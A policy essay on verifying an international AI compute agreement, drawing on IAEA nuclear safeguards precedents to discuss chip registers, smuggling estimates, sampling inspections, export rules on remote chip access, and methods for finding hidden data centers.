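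A full material balance was of little help because most of the uranium that enters an enrichment plant leaves it as depleted uranium, which the operator considered nearly worthless and had not measured carefully. The team's first balance showed a discrepancy. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from a US national laboratory, one inspector explains that he instead used 15 years of operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could reasonably have produced. He did not know the declared figure until he had finished. The team then examined many thousands of records and studied chemical losses specific to the plant, which greatly reduced the discrepancy. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concludes that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made.

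In September 1992, the IAEA reported no evidence that anything was missing from South Africa's declaration. Six months later, South Africa's president revealed that the country had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. The IAEA's finding remained valid because the weapons program had returned the last of its highly enriched uranium ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. A complete inventory of what a state has now may therefore reveal little about what it did before.

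The agency was also lucky that South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s, since safeguards agreements oblige states to keep them for only five years. The government cooperated too, and the inspector doubts his team could have understood the plant without the people who had worked there.

### North Korea's plutonium samples

North Korea offered far less help. In 1992 it declared about 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explains how laboratory analysis contradicted this. Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes where technicians had handled freshly purified plutonium. Purification removes americium-241, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 decays with a half-life of about 14 years, so the ratio of the two isotopes shows when the plutonium was last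 purified. Americium-241 reaches about 5 percent of the remaining plutonium-241 after one year, 10 percent after two, and 16 percent after three. The wipes pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Inspectors also compared the mix of plutonium isotopes in the declared product with the mix in the waste. If both had come from the same fuel, the mixes should have matched, but they did not. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council that the product and the waste were like gloves from different pairs (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch meant that there had to be more plutonium and more waste somewhere.

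The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To find out, inspectors needed to examine the rest of the waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. According to Blix, a few kilograms of plutonium are no larger than a fist, but separating one kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. Satellite photographs showed two apparent waste sites that North Korea had buried or landscaped. North Korea called them military sites, refused to let inspectors take samples there, and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. Albright estimated that the undeclared plutonium might total 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. Nearly thirty years later, the IAEA (2022) still could not verify North Korea's declarations.

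Computation leaves no comparable residue, since the heat a chip gives off while training a model soon dissipates. The closest substitute is to compare a country's visible AI activity with its chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted China's chips by source and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion estimate, based on the compute needed to train and serve Chinese models, was nearly the same. If a state declared far fewer chips than its known AI services required, inspectors would have reason to question the declaration. But the 90 percent interval on the chip count is 1.8 to 4.8 million, so this test would catch only very large omissions, and it would not account for models that a state kept secret.

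### Production and sales records for chips

The South African method carries over better because chip production leaves records at a small number of companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips below 14 nanometers in 2023.

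Inspectors can check these companies' records against one another. Suppose memory makers report shipping 6 million memory stacks for a chip that carries six. The packaging plants should then report about a million finished chips, and a report of 900,000 would need an explanation. The shortfall may be innocent, since some stacks sit in warehouses and some chips fail during packaging. But a dishonest manufacturer could write off good chips as scrap, much as an enrichment plant could hide a theft inside its measurement error. To catch this, inspectors could require the manufacturer to keep its rejects, and could then count them.

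Lithography machines offer a check earlier in the supply chain. ASML's customer list shows where advanced chips could be made, and the machines' operating logs would show roughly how many wafers each plant had processed. Like South Africa's electricity figures, these logs would set an upper limit on what the plant could have produced.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would track each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data center. Any plant that could not be tracked would have to stop production. They think this would be technically sufficient today, though their assessment excludes legal and commercial obstacles. Inspectors would then need to look for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

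That initial search is the hard part, because millions of chips are already in use. Sales records are the obvious starting point. From public information alone, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder and leave about a million unaccounted for.

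These figures reflect what outsiders can learn, and an inspectorate could demand more. Epoch AI works mainly from industry research, company statements and financial disclosures, whereas inspectors with access to Nvidia's invoices would start from actual shipments. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* attributes 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 to five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Most of the compute therefore belongs to companies that keep good records. Chips are harder to account for when they went to small buyers, resellers or companies that no longer exist.

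Before they agree on anything else, governments could require companies to preserve chip production and shipping records. This would cost little, and nobody can recreate the records once they are lost. Nvidia released its A100 in 2020, so under the IAEA's five-year rule, the period for keeping the first sales records would already have ended.

### What a random sample can and cannot find

With a register in hand, inspectors would visit data centers and look for a sample of the listed chips. If a fraction *p* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one missing chip is

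P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing chip. This chance hardly depends on the length of the list, so 300 checks would be enough for a register of one million chips or ten million. If only 0.1 percent of the chips are missing, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95 percent.

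None of this reveals a chip that the state never listed. Inspectors draw their sample from the register, so they cannot select an unlisted chip, whether they check 300 entries or all of them. A state could leave half its chips off the register and still pass every such inspection.

The remedy is to draw the sample from the manufacturers' shipping records instead. Inspectors could pick 300 serial numbers at random and look for each one in the states' registers. If 1 percent of the chips shipped had gone undeclared, the inspectors would find at least one number missing from the registers about 95 percent of the time, by the same formula. The shipping records would also list the first buyer of each missing chip, which gives investigators somewhere to start. This method works only as far as the manufacturers' records are complete, and it fails for chips from a plant that the inspectors do not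 know about.

This kind of comparison has already revealed one apparent gap. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's own catalog of its sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts the other 50,000 as possibly diverted to China. Nobody has proved where those chips went, but checking only the 86,000 listed processors would not have revealed the gap.

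### How many chips have gone missing

Smuggling to China suggests how large such gaps can get without a register. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

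Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations as having left legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Megaspeed gap and an indictment of employees of the American server maker Supermicro account for nearly 90 percent of that total. Prosecutors accuse the Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

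The second approach started from the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypassed dealers. The median estimate was about 700,000. Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with random values for the uncertain inputs and averaged the results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate.

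Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that is publicly known. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range from 10 to 80 percent. Across that range, the implied total varies from 10 times the number of known smuggled chips to 1.25 times. No direct evidence shows which rate is right. The interval for the combined estimate may also be somewhat too narrow, because averaging two estimates reduces their spread most when their errors are independent, and these two rely on some of the same chips and press reports.

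Other estimates are lower but compatible. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gave a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone. ChinaTalk, building partly on that work, estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. News of the Supermicro indictment alone had raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000, so these figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

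Even so, the low estimate is large enough to matter. With inspections every 90 days, about 320 missing H100s could complete a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft between inspections, and the median smuggling estimate is about 2,000 times that number. The smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, so a single secret cluster containing all of them is unlikely, but a state would need to gather only a tiny fraction of them for such a run.

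An agreement would have to persuade the owners of these chips to declare them. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so the owners may have little to fear from their own government. Their suppliers are at greater risk, because American prosecutors could use a serial number on an international register to trace whoever diverted the chip. A promise not to use the register for prosecutions might lead to more declarations, though it would be an awkward concession for the US government.

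### Chips that move after the count

A complete register can become inaccurate within months if chips are smuggled. CNAS collected reports of smugglers who used overseas shell companies and relabeled shipments as tea or toys. Customs data can reveal some smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such mismatches show that goods moved without proper records, but they do not identify the chips or their buyers.

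Location verification would establish roughly where each chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 4 milliseconds after the server sent the number proves that the chip is within 600 kilometers of the server. If the server were in Singapore, that reply would show that the chip is not in China. Cables and routers add delay, which can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer.

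Ansari reports an estimate that a software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has security features that could support it. The key is the weak point, because anyone who extracted it could put it in another device near the server and send the chip elsewhere. Ansari expects that versions with strong protection against such tampering still need research. An owner can also stop answering, in which case inspectors would know which chip to ask about but not where it had gone.

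In 2025, US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported AI chips. CNAS argued that the government could do much the same without a new law by making periodic proof of location a condition of export licenses. The main US export rule of November 2026 instead focuses on who uses the chips.

### Rented chips

A company can train a model on a chip it does not possess. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Southeast Asian countries became leading importers of advanced AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Chinese companies, which could not buy the chips, could apparently rent time on them there. ChinaTalk estimates that China had access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents this way, more than it had from legal imports, smuggling or domestic production. The estimate ranges from 600,000 to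 1.8 million, and ChinaTalk considers it its least certain figure.

ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers could use this capacity for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems too reassuring. Delay is a problem when distant data centers train one model together, but a developer in Beijing can direct a training run entirely inside one building in Malaysia.

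The November rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addresses this practice. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside export controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license for advanced chips in any data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires a license to export such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

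The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days. The rule would be too loose to enforce MIRI's limit but easily tight enough for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

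Several provisions of the BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips would be useful in a treaty. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule's threshold counts linked data centers together, so an operator cannot escape it by dividing the work among buildings. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Exporters must keep records of how foreign data centers check their customers' ownership, and must treat a refusal to provide information as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that existing providers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports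 and power use. Those disclosures would give inspectors another set of records to compare.

The rule also has weaknesses. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, although the chips that run them may also be able to train other models. It may be open to legal challenge, because BIS earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the agency authority over remote access. And the rule relies on data centers to find out who their customers are, but customers can hide their identities behind shell companies.

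An international register that listed only each chip's owner and location would not show who uses rented chips. A physical count can confirm that a chip is where the host country says it is, even when a company in another country decides what it computes. Each entry would therefore also need to name the main users, and the host would have to update it whenever a large customer changed.

### How long chip production will stay concentrated

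Smuggling and renting make chips hard to track once they leave the factory, but few factories produce them, which is an advantage over the nuclear case. Ordinary engineering workshops can make many centrifuge parts. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan supplied several countries' centrifuge programs through dealers and workshops from Malaysia to Turkey, but such workshops can't make frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret plant for these chips infeasible today and expect it to remain so for the next few years.

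In China, however, foreign suppliers no longer dominate, so Nvidia's sales records can no longer give even an approximate total. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents, half of the computing power it counts as physically in the country, and that about 700,000 of those came from Huawei. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that, at least by rated speed, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power after Nvidia's official exports paused. Real performance may be lower than the rated speed, and calling Huawei's chips "domestic" can be misleading, since CNAS notes that TSMC fabricated some of them.

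China's domestic chip production weakens export controls more than it weakens verification. Export controls depend on production staying in friendly countries, so every chip China makes for itself reduces their effect. Treaty inspectors need only know where the factories are and be able to enter them. China's advanced plants are few, large and hard to hide, so they could be monitored like TSMC's if Beijing agreed. The United States would probably have to accept equivalent inspections of its own plants and persuade Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to open their companies' records.

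Ansari warns that time is running out to introduce such controls while production is concentrated enough to make them practical. The more ambitious safeguards, which are built into the chips, would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Governments could collect factory records and serial numbers without that wait. If they began soon, they could have a usable production history before Chinese manufacturing grows much larger, provided China kept one too.

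## Searching for hidden data centers

Shipping records can show that chips are missing from a country's register, but investigators would still have to find the building that holds them. The IAEA had little experience searching for hidden facilities before 1991.

### How the IAEA learned to look beyond declared sites

Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research center about twice a year to check the fuel of its declared reactors. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on uranium enrichment. They had chosen electromagnetic separation, a method from the 1940s that uses a lot of electricity and that Western analysts considered obsolete. Western intelligence had not identified the main plant, at Tarmiya, as nuclear. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. In June 1991,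 they photographed trucks carrying separation equipment away from a site near Falluja while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

Few governments would accept such powers unless they had just lost a war. The IAEA's members negotiated a milder version, the Additional Protocol of 1997. Besides nuclear material, a state that adopts it reports on its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle, its makers of centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state has not listed.

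Environmental sampling can detect uranium enrichment because centrifuges leak tiny amounts of the uranium gas they process. The gas reacts with moisture in the air to form particles, often about a thousandth of a millimeter across, which settle on walls, floors and clothing. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235 almost everywhere on Earth, so a particle with 20 percent must have come from an enrichment program. The evidence also lasts, since uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

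Cleaning a building well enough to defeat this test is difficult. In 2003, Iran delayed sampling at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, while it renovated the building. When inspectors took samples that August, they still found particles of enriched uranium, and Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there.

But a swab is useful only once inspectors know which building to enter. For Iran's two main enrichment plants, other people supplied the location and inspectors then confirmed what was there. An Iranian opposition group publicly named a secret site at Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors who went there the following February found a pilot plant and large underground halls under construction. Western intelligence agencies discovered Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran reported it to the IAEA in September 2009, days before the American, British and French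 leaders announced it publicly.

### What gives a data center away

A large hidden data center would be easier to notice than Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow, because AI chips use far more electricity than centrifuges. Proving afterwards what it had been used for would be harder, because computation leaves no physical trace like uranium particles. A chip's working memory empties when the power goes off, and an operator can erase the disks. If the operator removed the chips before inspectors arrived, the remaining transformers and cooling plant would show that someone had run a lot of computers there, but not what they had computed. Inspectors would need to catch the site in operation, or find records of the work or people who could describe it.

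Cooling equipment is the best visual clue, because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip comes out as heat that must be removed from the building. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI estimates the power of American data centers from satellite images, by counting the fans on their cooling units and measuring the fans' diameter. The true cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate, depending on fan speed, but the estimate is accurate enough to tell a large site from a small one.

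Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how this clue weakens as sites shrink. The table gives their figures for three sizes.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Continuous power | Usual cooling equipment | How common the equipment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rare on a building this small: 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower |
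| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | Found on 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

The largest of these sites would fit into about 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers would look odd beside such a small building. The smallest would fit inside a 12-meter container. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but only of the same equipment, and they need permission to enter the country's airspace.

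Power consumption also becomes a weaker signal as data centers get smaller. A data center uses nearly constant power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less when people go home. An electricity company would certainly notice a 10 MW load, but it might not know what the customer was doing. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. US officials have identified 137 such mines, with an average capacity of about 75 MW. A 1 MW load could belong to a large hospital or a cold store, and a 100 kW load to any of millions of businesses. Utility records are also useless if the state refuses to share them or the site generates its own power.

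Infrared satellites can detect heat directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run continuously. The paper doubts that satellites could distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. A small site gives off no more heat than the ordinary businesses it resembles, so infrared images are unlikely to help much in finding sites too small for their cooling equipment to stand out.

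Construction is visible for a limited time. Satellites can photograph a large site, its substation, and its power lines as they are built. Seismic or acoustic sensors can detect underground digging, but they have to be near the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. A site of 100 chips needs no construction if its owner already has a suitable building.

Investigators could also look for hidden data centers through procurement. A data center needs many specialized components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' public statements and confidential records to find hidden sites. An order for large chillers and transformers would be suspicious if they weren't going to a declared data center. A 1 MW site would be harder to detect this way because its equipment orders would look like a hotel's.

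Staff and whistleblowers can help reveal data centers of any size, although smaller sites employ fewer people who might talk. One informed person can be enough, as Natanz showed. Outsiders who rely on published information are much worse at finding obscure sites. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI expects to miss data centers that appear in no news reports, rumors or existing databases. Existing lists are also uneven, so the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images as an independent check.

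All of these clues work poorly if the hidden chips are inside a declared data center, where the extra power and cooling attract little attention. Iraq similarly hid enrichment work at Tuwaitha, a declared nuclear site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a plant's layout against its design drawings, so that inspectors would notice a room that isn't on the plans.

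### The 10,000-chip limit

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an agreement into three problems: stopping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, keeping new chips from going to unmonitored sites, and finding the hidden chips that already exist. The first two have crude last resorts, since an inspectorate can cut the power to a monitored data center if monitoring fails and halt chip production if tracking fails. It has no such option for a data center it hasn't found. They conclude that the search for hidden chips will be the first of the three to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls.

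They expect most sites of at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents to be detectable if the owner makes no special effort to hide them. If the owner does, they think inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Sales research would probably leave about a million chips without a known owner, which roughly limits how large a single hidden cluster could be.

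The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because it depends mainly on one program, which Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below 10 MW, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Those four misses show that small sites are hard for this program to detect, but they don't prove that such sites are impossible to find. Koopmanschap and Barten say that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about.

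Whether a blind spot of this size matters depends on the compute threshold. The next table shows how long hidden H100s running at 40 percent utilization would take to reach various thresholds.

| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
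| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

A site with 10,000 chips could match the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about 10 days. Matching GPT-4 would take two months, and matching GPT-5 a little over six months. These estimates use the training totals listed in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026).

If an agreement prohibited training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a hidden site of 10,000 chips would need eight years to exceed the limit, so inspectors could concentrate on much larger sites. Existing methods could find those, at least if the owner is not hiding them very carefully. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require inspectors to find sites with a few hundred chips or fewer, which look like ordinary commercial buildings. Satellites are of little use for finding sites that small, so inspectors would have to rely on chip records and informants.

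### Challenge inspections

Satellite images and rumors can only point to a building, so inspectors have to go inside to check what it contains. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that the host state has not declared. The best-known model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The host can shroud sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

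No member is known to have used this right. A false accusation embarrasses the accuser, and after decades without a request, making one would look like a serious escalation. Quotas might make inspections more routine, as they did under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which gave its members a limited number of challenge inspections. Random inspections might also help, because they don't accuse anyone. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that its draft agreement would let the United States and China inspect sites at random as well as on suspicion.

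Random visits are practical only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Two determined governments could visit many of these within a few years. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for data centers above 0.1 MW. A disguised site would also be missing from the list of sites to visit.

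Delays in admitting inspectors also do more harm than in the nuclear case. Twelve hours is too short to remove every particle of uranium from a building, but it is long enough to stop a training run and erase its files. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors monitor vehicles leaving a site before the inspectors enter it. An AI agreement would need the same provision, because the chips are the main evidence and racks of them can be moved.

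### Underwater data centers

Several companies have put servers in sealed capsules on the seabed, where cold water cools them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, whereas Microsoft's Project Natick, a trial off Orkney that ended in 2020, drew 0.24 MW.

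Once the cluster was running, it would be hard to detect. Except in shallow or calm water, its heat would usually disperse so widely in open coastal water that the surface would warm by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, which a floating microphone might pick up from 5 to 20 kilometers away. Territorial waters extend 22 kilometers from the coast, so inspectors would usually need the host's permission to listen. They would also have to distinguish the hum from that of wind farms, pumping stations and ships' generators. An underwater drone could show whether a cluster was there by imaging the seabed with sonar, but the agreement would have to allow this too.

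Construction would be much easier to spot. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the necessary power cables. Most carry transponders that report their position, and monitors can use radar satellites to look for ships that have switched theirs off. Teague and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30 shipyards worldwide can make large pressure vessels, and monitors could watch those too.

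Ships would probably have to visit an underwater data center repeatedly for repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians on land can clean a fiber connection or replace a failed part in minutes. Underwater, the operator would need either many spares or regular visits from the surface.

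Teague and colleagues consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Their reasoning is persuasive but depends partly on timing, because a cluster whose cables were laid before anyone began watching ships would have passed its most visible stage.

### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could also train a model without any large site. Newer training methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and send each other much less data, so ordinary internet connections may be enough to link them. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, modeled a developer who splits a training run among sites that are each too small to need registration under MIRI's draft.

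Heat and electricity use would not reveal such sites, so enforcement would rely on monitoring internet traffic and in-person visits. Finding one site might prove little, because its owner could deny any connection with the others. Rahman's simulation suggests that a handful of small sites could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within two years, while 10²⁶ would take several thousand sites. As the number of sites grows, the chips become less efficient and costs rise steeply.

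These results are extrapolations, and nobody has publicly trained a frontier model this way. The largest successful decentralized run has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The post also cites an estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could arrange in secret. But Rahman's scenario uses AI chips, so that estimate does not rule it out.

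MIRI has since revised its draft so that registration would depend on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. The memory limit would be 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to set up and maintain tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI thinks it impossible to guarantee that none of them would report the operation. A challenge inspection at one site might also turn up evidence that led to the rest.

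That argument is strong for frontier-scale runs but much weaker at MIRI's own limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Even a fivefold increase would turn a handful of sites into a few dozen at most, which a small, loyal team could look after. To prevent a violation on that scale, inspectors would have to account for almost every chip before anyone hid it.

Detection is likely to get harder. Ansari warns that if distributed training continues to scale, frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. He also cites a skeptical researcher, Mueller, who regards AI compute as simply distributed computing and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computing infrastructure in general. Mueller's view goes too far while frontier training still depends on specialized chips from a few factories, but it would become more convincing if ordinary hardware were sufficient.

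### Plan A and the chips that nobody finds

No search will find everything, so an agreement has to work even if some compute stays hidden. The most detailed attempt to estimate how much hidden compute would be tolerable is *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones, and move both into licensed data centers that each side can audit. The two countries then let AI advance at an agreed pace and delay superintelligence until 2040.

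Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, reports that the forecasters expect the two governments to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most sit in giant data centers and sales records would lead to many of the rest. The forecasters calculate that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it hid the remaining 1.5 percent and used it all for military AI. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox similarly puts about 99 percent of the relevant compute in large data centers that states could declare.

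States could declare a much larger share of the world's compute than outsiders have located. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI's public catalog, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 percent of the world's AI chips. Governments with inspectors and sales records should do far better, but nobody has tested whether they could reach 98.5 percent. On Epoch AI's median estimate, chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 make up about 3 percent of the world total. Even if the two governments found every other chip, they would have to find at least half of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5 percent.

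Plan A treats a covert project as disadvantaged because it has relatively little compute. One reader of the scenario asked why such a project would need more than ten years to finish what the leading companies would otherwise have done in about one. The AI Futures Project replied that compute drives most progress and that the covert project has very little of it. The scenario gives the project about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so the project has about 1/200 of the compute used for that research. If one state hid the full 1.5 percent of the world's compute, it would have 3 million H100-equivalents, six times as many as the scenario assumes.

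The estimate also depends on algorithms improving slowly. Plan A would make most AI research public, so a covert project could read it, but regulators would hold back algorithmic progress and let legal developers advance mainly by adding chips. By a rough calculation, if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the standard estimate of past progress, 500,000 chips could do the work that 100 million would do today after about five years. At the lowest published rate, 1.6 times a year, this would take about eleven years. "More than a decade" is therefore plausible only if regulators slow research a great deal, or if past gains depended on scale that a covert project would lack.

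In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reply on the project's behalf estimated a roughly 10 percent chance that a covert effort would build AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The estimate assumed that the effort would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal, and that it could not secretly use the best legal AI systems for its research because monitors would watch how people used them. The same reply gave a 50 percent chance that the deal would collapse or weaken badly by then, which makes political failure much more likely than a successful covert effort.

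Critics disagree about which assumption is weakest. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to the claim that the arrangement requires no trust, because each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and whoever settled disputes. He adds that many of the systems needed for verification do not exist yet, which the project acknowledges in its own assessment. His objection to the word "trustless" is fair, though arms control treaties have worked with imperfect trust.

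Several readers worried more about a breakthrough that would let a dangerous model run on modest hardware. The project's side replied that years of searching for radically better designs have had little success, and that large jumps at low levels of compute have been rare. This is reasonable evidence about the next few years but weaker evidence about a period of more than ten years, especially with capable AI systems helping with the research. Another reader argued that states seldom cheat by building one big secret facility and are more likely to interfere quietly and deniably, below the level that would provoke retaliation. The plan gives no measured limit on how much of such interference its monitors would miss.

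Other readers thought the plan too pessimistic about covert projects. One put the chance that spies would expose such a project above 70 percent and suggested that most of its chips would fail after about five years. If new chips were controlled, a covert project could not replace the failed ones, and its disadvantage would grow every year.

The same reader preferred to dismantle the chip industry altogether. One of the forecasters replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make hidden chips more valuable. A secret stock of 100,000 chips would matter little next to the hundreds of millions of legal chips in Plan A, but it could be the largest AI cluster anywhere if the world had given up AI chips.

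## Checking what declared chips have computed

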